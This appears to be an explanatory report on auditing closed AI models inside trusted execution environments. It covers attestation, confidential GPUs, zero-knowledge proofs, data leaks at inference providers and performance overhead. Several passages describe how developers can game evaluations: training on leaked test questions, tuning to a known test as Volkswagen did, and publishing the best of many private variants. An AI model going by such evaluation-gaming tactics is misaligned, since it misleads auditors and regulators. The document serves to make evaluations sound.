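# Auditing AI models inside trusted execution environments: procedure, trust assumptions and known weaknesses

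## What trusted execution environments are and why an AI audit might use one

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an area inside a computer that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the staff who administer it. Phones already use TEEs for biometric unlocking and for guarding cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing", as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes. Using them to test AI models is newer. An enclave can run an outside tester's secret questions on a company's secret model and release only the score.

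### The two-sided confidentiality problem

Auditors mostly test an AI model by giving it questions or tasks and grading its responses. Secrecy isn't a problem with an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained network), so the auditor can run the test in private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so either the auditor sends the questions there or the developer hands over the weights.

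Suppose a developer D has a closed model and an auditor A has a few hundred unpublished questions about, say, breaking into computer networks. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the conflict between two such parties a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. $P_D$ is everything D wants to keep from A, and $R_A$ is everything A needs from D to do the audit. $P_A$ and $R_D$ are the same with the parties swapped. The problem is mutual when $P_D \cap R_A$ and $P_A \cap R_D$ are both non-empty. A needs access to the model, which D guards. D doesn't need A's questions themselves, but it does want to know that A is staying within the agreed limits and handling its access securely. The simplest way to find out is to watch A work, which exposes the questions.

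D's reluctance is largely about money and theft. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training a leading commercial model at tens of millions of dollars, on 2024 figures, and anyone who copies the weights gets the result for nothing. National security is also a concern. The research organisation RAND has set out five security levels for protecting advanced models. According to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report, the report strongly recommends confidential computing for the two highest levels, which are meant to protect against nation-states. D may therefore want enclaves whether or not anybody audits it. As for giving the weights to A, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has ever received a frontier model's weights unencrypted in order to protect a benchmark.

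A's main worry is contamination. If the questions get into training data, the next model may simply remember the answers, and its score will no longer measure ability. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student peeking at the exam paper beforehand. Contamination seems to be common. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that contamination inflates scores more when more material has leaked and when the model is larger.

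Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, because a test of hacking knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge. A developer that knows exactly what A will measure can also tune its model for that measurement. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose software recognised an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. They suggest that the company could not have built this software without such detailed knowledge of the test procedure. An AI developer would find this easier, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

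The usual compromise is for A to send the questions through D's API, the interface customers' software uses to reach the model, and for D to promise not to log them, though A cannot verify this. Because of this risk, the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark kept a "semi-private" set of puzzles for closed models. They tested OpenAI's o3 only on that set and held back the fully private one.

Some AI providers have recently failed to keep such promises. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique web links and working credentials that nobody would use without having read the prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that three providers were breached and that "zero data retention" settings were ignored. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*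 (Constantin, 2026), none of the three knew of its breach until Dragos contacted them, and in the largest breach the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (OpenRouter, 2026) describes how OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to third-party hosts, dropped three hosts and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. These incidents show that a provider can make its promise sincerely and still lose the data if an attacker is already inside the machine, though none of them shows a leading developer mishandling an auditor's questions.

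One could argue that an auditor shouldn't keep its tests secret, because a secret test may be a bad test and outside evaluations need public scrutiny too. One could also argue that developers should be told more about the tests because they know their own models best. Anthropic staff wrote in 2023, after an audit by the group now called METR, that they could have helped it find more had they known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues find the case for scrutiny compelling, but think that an accreditation scheme for auditors could supply much of it without publishing the tests. On collaboration, they answer that the developer can tell the auditor more about the model without being told more about the test. The auditor may then waste time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence is probably worth that.

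### Why the machine's operator can normally read everything

Suppose a developer D and an auditor A rent a machine from a cloud operator C. D uploads the model's weights, A uploads the test questions, and neither can open the other's files. Both now have to trust C, because C controls the layers of the computer beneath their software.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the layers roughly in the order they start. At power-on, a small program in the chip's read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware, which sets up the memory and attached devices. The firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and manages all access to the hardware for the programs above it. Cloud data centres add a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each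 with its own operating system. The application, here the program that runs D's model on A's questions, sits on top and has the fewest privileges.

A lower layer can read the memory of the layer above because it allocates that memory. When the application uses a memory address, the operating system inside the virtual machine translates it into what appears to be a physical location. The hypervisor then translates that into the data's actual location on the memory chips. C's hypervisor controls this second translation, so it can find and read any of the data. It can also dump the whole memory, extract encryption keys from it or change the code as it runs (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). Encrypting the files on disk and in transit does not prevent this, because an ordinary processor keeps them unencrypted in memory while it works on them. Cloud companies respond with background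 checks and access audits. These may be sound, but they are rules for C's staff and do not change the hypervisor's ability to read memory.

### What the hardware adds

A TEE uses four features to prevent the hypervisor from reading the protected part of the machine while still letting it manage the machine.

*Isolation* means the processor blocks software outside the enclave from accessing its memory, however privileged that software is. Arm's TrustZone, for instance, splits memory into two "worlds" and prevents software in the ordinary world from accessing the secure world's memory.

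*Memory encryption* protects data that leaves the processor for the separate memory chips. The processor generates a fresh key when the enclave starts, encrypts whatever the enclave writes to memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. C's hypervisor can read only ciphertext, though it can still observe which addresses the enclave uses and when. Encryption alone does not stop a hostile hypervisor from putting back an old copy of the ciphertext or pointing the virtual machine at the wrong page of memory, because neither requires decryption. AMD's SEV-SNP, which Asad and colleagues explain, therefore also checks the relevant memory accesses against a table that the hypervisor cannot alter undetected, and raises a fault if an access does not match.

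A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings that the machine loads into the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. The hardware stores the measurement where later software cannot rewrite it.

*Attestation* sends the measurement to someone away from the machine. The chip puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with a key that the chip's maker certifies. Under the definition in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the report also contains a number or other challenge that the person checking chooses, so that C cannot pass off an old report as new.

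Isolation and encryption keep C out, but they are of little use to A unless A can tell which program is running inside. As Gloria Z puts it, "you can't have privacy without integrity". The program might, for example, copy every question to D.

So far this protects one customer against C. Protecting D and A against each other takes another step, which Trask and colleagues explain with the millionaires' problem. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave containing a short public program that accepts two balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running this program before either sends a balance.

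D and A can do the same with bigger inputs. They agree on a program that loads a model, asks it questions and releases a score. C starts the program in an enclave. D and A each check the attestation, then send their secrets through channels that only the enclave can decrypt. D never sees the questions, A never sees the weights, and C sees neither. Unlike in the millionaires' case, D's code for running the model may itself be a trade secret, and A can hardly approve a program without reading it. The roles can also overlap. In the 2026 pilot that Trask and colleagues report, Google DeepMind owned the model and Google's cloud ran the machine, so D and C were effectively one company and the enclave had to protect A from both.

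### From process enclaves to confidential GPUs

None of this was practical for large models until recently. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) classes the early TEEs, Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and Arm's TrustZone, as a first, process-based generation. SGX protects a single application. Machine learning was difficult in these enclaves because they had little memory and developers had to write software specially for them. Even a small language model of eight billion weights takes up about four gigabytes after heavy compression.

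The next generation, which includes AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protects a whole virtual machine. AMD first encrypted memory, then the processor's registers whenever control passes to the hypervisor, and finally added checks against tampering. Developers can run a more or less ordinary operating system and ordinary programs in a confidential virtual machine, and there is room for a model. Schnabl and colleagues ran safety benchmarks on a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B inside a Nitro enclave. Their enclave had only ordinary processor cores and produced just 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

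Confidential GPUs removed much of that obstacle. NVIDIA's H100 has a mode that extends the protected area from the processor to the GPU, and the pilot by Trask and colleagues used one such chip to run Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on reserve questions that no model had ever processed. Two years earlier, a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only the old GPT-2 model and five rows of test data. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that both were public. A single GPU cannot hold the largest models, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs. Trask and colleagues plan to use clusters of confidential GPUs next.

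### What an enclave leaves open

Attestation identifies the code that the machine loaded, but it doesn't show whether that code is any good. If somebody puts a back door in the program, the chip will still measure and sign the altered version. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". Whoever checks the attestation must already know which measurement belongs to trustworthy software, so somebody has to have read the software.

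An enclave also doesn't stop its own program from sending data out. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a personal AI assistant in a Nitro enclave and checks the attestation properly. The assistant relies on calls to Anthropic's Claude over the internet, so every prompt leaves the enclave even though the hardware works as designed. The Dragos affair is a less clear example, in which one of the three hosts that OpenRouter dropped was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). One company is too small a sample to support general claims about enclaves, but it is reason enough for A not to accept "we run it in a TEE" as an answer.

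C also controls the power and can stop the audit at any time. The parties must still trust some people. Trask and colleagues say that C and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees. Asad and colleagues are more cautious, requiring trust both in the chip maker and in whoever houses the machine, who must not physically tamper with it. Their caution is justified, because researchers have broken enclaves by physical means without the manufacturer's help. In a cloud, C usually houses the machine, so D and A must trust C's staff not to tamper with the memory chips, even though they distrust C's software.

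A developer can game a test without tampering with the machine that runs it. Trask and colleagues mention one that tried 27 private variants of its model on a public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, and published the best result. If D had done this in an enclave, all 27 runs could have had valid attestations, and A would still need a way to find out about the 26 unpublished results.

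## Deciding what must stay secret, from whom, and whether an enclave is the right tool

Before D and A rent a machine from C, they need to write down what each of them wants to hide and from whom. The list obviously includes D's weights and A's questions, but an audit has at least five other assets. Two of these are pieces of code, and they create a conflict because each side wants to hide its own code and inspect the other's.

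### Assets and adversaries

| Asset | Developer (D) | Auditor (A) | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Owns them | Must not see | Must not see |
| Architecture (how the layers fit together) | Owns it | May need the outline | Must not see, unless D has published it |
| Inference code, which runs the model | Owns it | Must know that it can't leak the questions | Must not see, if it is a trade secret |
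| Test questions | Must not see | Owns them | Must not see |
| Scoring code | Must know that it can't leak the weights | Owns it | Must not see, if it contains answers |
| Responses | Must not see, because they often give away the question | May need some for grading | Must not see |
| Scores | May usually see | May see | May see after publication |

"Everyone else" means C, outside attackers, the chip maker and states. An outside attacker who breaks into C's systems gains C's control over the software but, unlike C's staff, can rarely get physical access to the memory chips. The chip maker could use its signing keys to vouch for an enclave that doesn't exist. A state might do any of this through espionage or legal orders. A state may also be the auditor. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access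 to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI.

Responses and scores are sensitive. Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure of evaluation data and results as a high risk, and note that results reveal a model's known vulnerabilities. They rate model theft through ordinary queries as a medium risk, because someone can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers (distillation). An enclave that sends every response to A protects the weights file but does not prevent distillation.

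### What evaluators and developers ask for

The RUSI report draws on consultations and three workshops with 39 experts in total, including evaluators and people from the leading AI companies. It sorts access into three levels. Black-box access lets the evaluator send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds information or abilities such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each word or fine-tuning the model. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the activations, which are the numbers that pass between layers as the model runs.

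Evaluators mostly want more than black-box access. With prompts alone, they can try only a limited number of inputs, their choice of inputs biases the result, and they may misjudge why the model answered as it did. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to "sufficient access, information, time and resources" for outside evaluators, but nobody has settled how much is sufficient. Developers worry about theft, reverse engineering and tampering. Hurel and colleagues think both sides could accept an arrangement where evaluators request only the access a test needs and developers build environments that make it technically difficult to extract more. They list TEEs among the controls against theft of weights. An enclave seems to suit this compromise, since an evaluator's program could in principle read activations inside it and release only a result.

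The report, from a project Google supported, is mainly about the developer's risks, though. Its table of controls has no row for a developer that trains on the evaluator's questions, and two of the controls it recommends, session logging and the review of query patterns, would reveal A's questions to D. In a double-blind evaluation, D has to give up both and find another way to limit what A can extract, which in practice means restricting what the enclave may output.

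### Six security goals

Schnabl and colleagues set six goals for an audit inside an enclave. Suppose D wants to tell a regulator that its model refused 95% of A's requests for help with hacking.

*Model verifiability* means that the attestation includes hashes of the weights and of the code that runs them. Without it, D could load a more cautious model than the one it describes, and the 95% score would belong to that other model. *Audit verifiability* ties the result to an approved version of the test. Without it, somebody could drop the hardest hundred questions and report the score on the rest. *Confidentiality* covers both the weights and the test. If the questions leak, D can train its next model to refuse exactly those requests, which raises the score to 100% while the model remains just as willing to help with others.

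*Transparency* requires the parties to publish hashes of the enclave's software, the model and the test, along with build steps that outsiders can check. Otherwise the regulator has a validly signed hash but cannot tell which program it identifies. *Statelessness* means that each session starts with empty memory and leaves nothing behind. If A's questions stayed on the machine after a session, D could read them with a different program. *Output verifiability* gives customers evidence after the audit that a reply came from the audited model, because D could otherwise pass the audit with one model and sell another.

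Confidentiality and statelessness are about keeping secrets, while the other four goals are about producing evidence. Most alternatives to an enclave do only one of these well. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only stop the audit, and they concede that users may still be able to extract part of the model by prompting it.

### Contracts and secure rooms

The cheapest alternative, and the usual one, is for A to use D's API after D promises not to log the questions. A contract gives A a remedy only if A discovers a breach, and it would be hard to prove that a few hundred questions were in a training set of trillions of words. A also has to trust D's claim about which model answered.

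Agreements with outsiders don't reliably protect D either once those outsiders have the weights. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and inadequate protections.

D can instead invite A's staff into a supervised room with a machine from which they cannot export anything. The RUSI report lists such "no-export environments" as a control against theft, alongside security screening of personnel and requirements to destroy data afterwards. A's staff can look at activations and follow up on anything odd, which a program fixed in advance can't do. But D owns the machine and can record everything they type. If the room were on A's premises, A's questions would be protected, but D would have to hand over its weights.

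### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models. D publishes a commitment $\mathrm{Com}(W)$, which fixes the weights $W$ without disclosing them. A sends a prompt $x$ and gets back a response $y$ and a proof $\pi$. A then runs

$$\mathrm{Verify}(G, x, y, \mathrm{Com}(W), \pi),$$

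where $G$ is the model's architecture, which D has to make public. The check accepts when there are weights that match the commitment and make $G$ produce $y$ from $x$. A needs no special chip and doesn't have to trust a chip maker. However, D receives $x$ in readable form, so A's questions are as exposed as they would be through an API.

Until recently, these proofs were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-weight Llama model would take about 18 days, assuming a separate run of the prover for each token. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, a 2025 preprint by Xie, Lu and colleagues reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for the eight-billion-weight Llama-3 on a single processor core, without describing the experimental set-up.

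The figures from November 2026 are far better. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prover the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and A can check it in about 17 seconds. Per GPU, proving was about 72 times slower than running the model, and 94 times slower at the heaviest load.

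That is probably prohibitive for a service with millions of users, but an audit is much smaller. At 110 tokens per second, one GPU could prove 500 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 80 minutes. Proving time is therefore no longer a serious objection for a short question-and-answer test, but it still is for tests where the model works as an agent for hours and produces far more text.

A bigger problem is that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the one that follows the 1,024-token window (Solberg 2026, *Sable*). That might be enough for a multiple-choice question, but not for an essay. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of a reply and proves 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Each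 proof reveals a little about the weights, and by Solberg's estimate about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, whose weights D doesn't need to keep secret.

FlashProve and Sable also generate proofs for a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic. Deployed models normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the hardware and the order of operations. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5 agrees with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. Unless D sells the integer version, A would be auditing a model similar to the product, but not identical to it.

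*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the deployed model unchanged and proving random samples of its computation. It also hides the architecture. For now it is slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Under the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation on every response and still pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also relies on sampling and cuts the prover's work to milliseconds, but its proofs contain some of the weights, which a developer of a closed model is unlikely to accept.

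### Computing on hidden data

Two other cryptographic methods can hide A's questions as well as D's weights. In multi-party computation, several computers each hold a random-looking share of the inputs and exchange messages to compute the answer, but no single computer can reconstruct the inputs. With homomorphic encryption, A encrypts its questions, D runs the model on the ciphertext, and only A can decrypt the responses.

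This gives D and A the secrecy they want from an enclave without requiring them to trust a chip maker, but it is slower. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) says that both methods add significant overhead, and that for multi-party computation much of it comes from communication between the parties. Hiding the inputs doesn't by itself show that D used the right model, so A may also need a proof of that.

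An H100 in confidential mode, by contrast, loses between 2.9% and 15.4% of its throughput, according to measurements that Song cites.

| Method | Are A's questions hidden from D? | Are D's weights hidden from A? | Evidence of which model ran | Extra cost | Depth of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with a no-logging contract | By promise only | Yes, apart from distillation | D's word | Low | Mostly black-box |
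| Supervised room at D's site | No | A may view them but not take them away | What A can observe on D's machine | Staff time and travel | Up to white-box |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes, apart from distillation | Strong, but usually for an integer version | About 70 to 95 times the computation for FlashProve | Black-box |
| Multi-party or homomorphic computation | Yes | Yes, apart from distillation | Depends on the protocol | Significant | Mostly black-box |
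| Enclave | Yes, if the hardware holds | Yes, if the hardware holds | Attestation | About 3% to 15% of throughput | Whatever the agreed program computes |

### A rule for choosing

D and A should use an enclave if each has a secret that the other could exploit, if they can write the whole test as a program beforehand, and if the attackers they fear work through software. For example, a test that runs a reusable bank of hacking questions against a closed commercial model on a reputable cloud company's machine would meet these conditions. If any condition fails, another method is usually better.

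If D's weights are open, A can run the test on its own hardware. If A's questions are public, A needs evidence but not secrecy, and a zero-knowledge proof may be enough. If A trusts D to connect it to the right model, it can also send its questions through the API once and then retire them, but this gets expensive when experts have to write every question.

If A doesn't yet know what it is looking for, it needs to send people to examine the model in person. An enclave can run follow-up tests, but D and A must agree on a new program for each one, which makes open-ended exploration too slow.

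Attackers with physical access, whether a state or C's own staff, are the hardest case, because somebody both sides trust has to guard the machine. If D and A can't find such a guard, it makes sense to keep the machine in D's own data centre, because D can never recall leaked weights, whereas A can write new questions. A physical attack by D's staff would then threaten only A's questions, so A should bring only those it is willing to lose.

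An enclave cannot keep either side's secrets from the chip maker. If the chip maker is the adversary and both sides have something to hide, they have to use multi-party or homomorphic computation instead, probably with a much smaller model.

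## Choosing the hardware and estimating its cost

Once D and A have agreed to use an enclave, the choice of hardware depends mostly on the size of D's model. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, and it needs more memory for the text it is processing. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran very slowly on CPU cores with a model less than a hundredth that size, so D needs GPUs that the enclave can protect.

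### Comparing the platforms

| Platform | What it isolates | Who certifies it | Memory | Joining several GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine split off from a rented one | Amazon | A share of the rented machine's memory | No GPU |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel | As much ordinary memory as C assigns | Only with NVIDIA's confidential mode |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD | As much ordinary memory as C assigns | Only with NVIDIA's confidential mode |
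| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | The GPU, as an extension of a TDX or AMD virtual machine | NVIDIA, plus Intel or AMD | 80 GB per GPU | One GPU, or all eight in a machine with unencrypted links between them |
| NVIDIA B200 and B300 in confidential mode | The same | NVIDIA, plus Intel or AMD | 183 GB usable per B200, 288 GB per B300 | Up to eight, with encrypted links |

With Nitro, Amazon runs the machine, writes the hypervisor that enforces the isolation and signs the attestation. Nitro can still protect D and A from each other, but if C is Amazon and they distrust it, the attestation gives them no independent evidence. With TDX and SEV-SNP, the chip maker signs the attestation. Asad and colleagues explain that on AMD's chips, a small separate processor handles the keys and signatures, and the hypervisor cannot read its internal state. They think Intel's design differs mostly in naming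 and firmware details. Researchers have broken both TDX and SEV-SNP, so D and A can reasonably pick whichever one their cloud company pairs with the GPU they need.

NVIDIA's confidential mode requires TDX or SEV-SNP, so using it means trusting NVIDIA as well as Intel or AMD. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent study of the H100 from IBM Research and Ohio State University, point out that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU receives any of it, and has full authority to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore defeats the GPU's protection as well.

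### How a GPU joins the protected area

The processor normally blocks every device, including the GPU, from reading a confidential virtual machine's memory. The PCIe connection between the processor and the GPU is exposed because C can attach an analyser to it. The following sequence comes from the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and the study by Gu and colleagues.

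1. C switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU keeps the setting in a small memory chip and applies it only after the reset.
2. The GPU starts its firmware in stages and checks NVIDIA's signature on each stage before running it. It also raises a firewall that cuts C's software off from a protected region of GPU memory and from most of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings.
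3. C assigns the GPU to the confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver there performs a Diffie-Hellman key exchange with the GPU's firmware. Both sides compute the same secret from messages that C can read, but C cannot compute it. On the H100 they derive 44 keys from this secret, for different kinds and directions of traffic.
4. The GPU sends a signed report of its firmware and settings, and software in the virtual machine checks it. Otherwise C could have put an impostor at the other end of the key exchange. Programs can run on the GPU only after this check succeeds.
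5. The virtual machine loads the model and runs the test.
6. The GPU wipes its state and destroys the keys before C can give it to another customer.

During step 5, D's weights reach the GPU through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that C can read. The driver encrypts a block of weights inside the virtual machine and puts the ciphertext in the buffer. The GPU copies it across the PCIe connection and decrypts it inside the protected region. Results return the same way. AES-GCM, the encryption method, attaches a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect any alteration, and both ends count messages so that C cannot replay an old one.

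Commands such as "allocate this memory" pass through a shared queue to a controller on the GPU, and the driver encrypts their contents too. If the model occupies several GPUs, they exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Eight H100s can share one confidential virtual machine, but their NVLink traffic is unencrypted, which Gu and colleagues attribute to performance. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, encrypts NVLink traffic.

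### Which memory is encrypted

The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, but data in the GPU's protected region is plaintext because the GPU has to compute on it, and only the firewall keeps C out. Asad and Grunseid, whose performance study is discussed below, describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too, which contradicts Gu and colleagues' account.

The difference matters less than it might seem, because the H100's memory sits in the same package as the GPU. An attacker can insert a device between a processor and its memory modules, but doing the same on an H100 would require opening the package, with a high chance of destroying the chip. In its white paper, NVIDIA promises protection against "basic physical attacks" on connections such as PCIe but excludes sophisticated ones.

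Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire register space from outside, which took about four million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values. NVIDIA has not documented the purpose of every one of these locations, and the researchers ask it to do so.

They also found gaps in the command channel. The driver encrypts a command's contents but leaves its headers and the markers for which command comes next readable. C could see when commands are in progress and might be able to repeat, skip or reorder some by changing the markers. C could also learn something about the size of a large transfer from how long it takes. None of this let the researchers read a model's weights or a user's prompts.

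They could not fully inspect the path that carries those weights and prompts, because it runs through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software. They saw CUDA fetch encryption keys and inferred the rest. Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide some further evidence in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They monitored the decryption function while a GPU sent 8.25 GiB back to the virtual machine, and counted 8.44 GiB passing through it. CUDA therefore seems to have encrypted all of that traffic, at least in that direction.

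### How much speed an audit loses

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have a commercial interest in finding a small performance loss, but they designed their test carefully. They ran each workload with protection on and off on one machine with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks, model files and GPUs. They restarted the machine between runs because a GPU left in a bad state by earlier work could give slow results. An early run without a restart showed a 16% loss on a workload that actually loses 2%.

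| Workload | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 2,048-token replies | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | About 3% |
| The same, but 256-token replies | 8 | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B with patched software | 1 | About 1%, and 6.5% at worst |
| Qwen3-8B with unpatched software | 1 | 34% to 39% |
| Training, 16-bit arithmetic | 8 | 11% to 13% |
| Training, 8-bit arithmetic | 8 | 24% |

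The paper summarises these results as a loss of 1% to 3% for well-configured inference, 30% to 40% for poorly configured software, and 10% to 13% for training. The training range excludes the 8-bit run.

The GPU computes about as fast as before. Most of the loss on a single GPU comes from giving it instructions. A language model produces each token through a long series of small operations, and the processor normally launches them one by one. Each launch took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because it has to cross the encrypted command channel. For $n$ launches per token step, the extra time is roughly

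$$t_{\text{extra}} \approx n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}.$$

To test this, Asad and Grunseid wrote a bare imitation of a language model with about 181 launches per step. With protection, a step took 6,358 microseconds instead of 2,644, or 2.41 times as long. When they recorded the whole step as a "CUDA graph", a list of operations that the GPU replays after a single command, the protected version took 1.04 times as long as the unprotected one. The experiment supports their explanation, but the formula predicts about 2,200 extra microseconds per step without the CUDA graph, and they measured about 3,700. Asad and Grunseid describe 12 microseconds per launch as a minimum, and they measured about 31 on a machine with eight protected GPUs.

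Serving programs normally copy each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, unpatched software makes the GPU wait for the copy to finish, so on Qwen3-8B the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread largely fixes this. As of June 2026 the change was not yet standard in the common serving programs, so D and A should check for it.

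With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic adds overhead that software cannot remove. Most of it occurs while the model reads the prompt, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data at once, and a long reply spreads it over more tokens. A multiple-choice test is therefore close to the worst case, since the model reads a whole question to produce a single letter. Asad and Grunseid tested nothing shorter than 256 tokens, so on eight GPUs it would be prudent to expect a performance loss of at least 14%.

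NVIDIA has an even more obvious interest in reporting a small performance loss. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance for the B300. NVIDIA's results for a 397-billion-weight Qwen model show throughput losses from 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging nearly 4%, and only two of the fourteen settings lost 2% or less. These losses are still broadly consistent with Asad and Grunseid.

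For budgeting, suppose an audit would normally take $h$ hours on $g$ GPUs at a price of $p$ per GPU-hour. If protection removes a fraction $\ell$ of throughput, the rental cost is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{p\,g\,h}{1-\ell}.$$

Ten hours on eight GPUs is 80 GPU-hours, which rises to about 82 with a 3% loss, 93 with a 14.4% loss and 131 with a 39% loss. Even the badly configured version is affordable for a one-off test, though the same loss would be serious for a company serving customers all year. Loading the model is also slower, at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6 in one measurement. At those rates, loading 150 gigabytes onto one GPU takes about 43 seconds instead of 3, which hardly matters if D loads the model once. Asad and Grunseid did not time the attestation or the start of the virtual machine. For a short audit, the staff time for setup probably costs more than the lost GPU time.

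### Models that need more than one machine

Eight B200s together have 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory. A model with a trillion weights would fit at one byte per weight, leaving about 460 gigabytes for the text being processed, but it would not fit at two bytes per weight. Supermicro's *Secure AI* lists 288 gigabytes for each B300, or 2,304 for eight, which would be enough for the two-byte version. D could also compress a larger model to fit, provided it sells the compressed version too.

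If the model still doesn't fit, D has to split it across machines. Network cards can normally write straight into a GPU's memory, but confidential mode blocks this. Data has to go from the first GPU to its processor, across the network to the second processor, and through another bounce buffer to the second GPU. The encrypted path between processor and GPU carries around 10 gigabytes per second at best, whereas Supermicro lists 1.8 terabytes per second for NVLink on the B300. Asad and Grunseid described this obstacle but did not measure any model running across several machines, so their 1% to 3% figure does not apply here.

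An audit could probably still run the model across two machines. If D puts the first half of the model's layers on one machine and the second half on the other, only the activations at the boundary have to cross between them. If each token produces 16,000 numbers of two bytes, a 10,000-token prompt produces 320 megabytes, which takes about a thirtieth of a second to send at 10 gigabytes per second. Extra copies and network encryption would add to this, but an audit can tolerate delays that paying customers would not. Splitting every layer across both machines would be much slower, because they would have to exchange data at each layer. Either way, A has to check the attestation of both machines and confirm that the link between them is encrypted.

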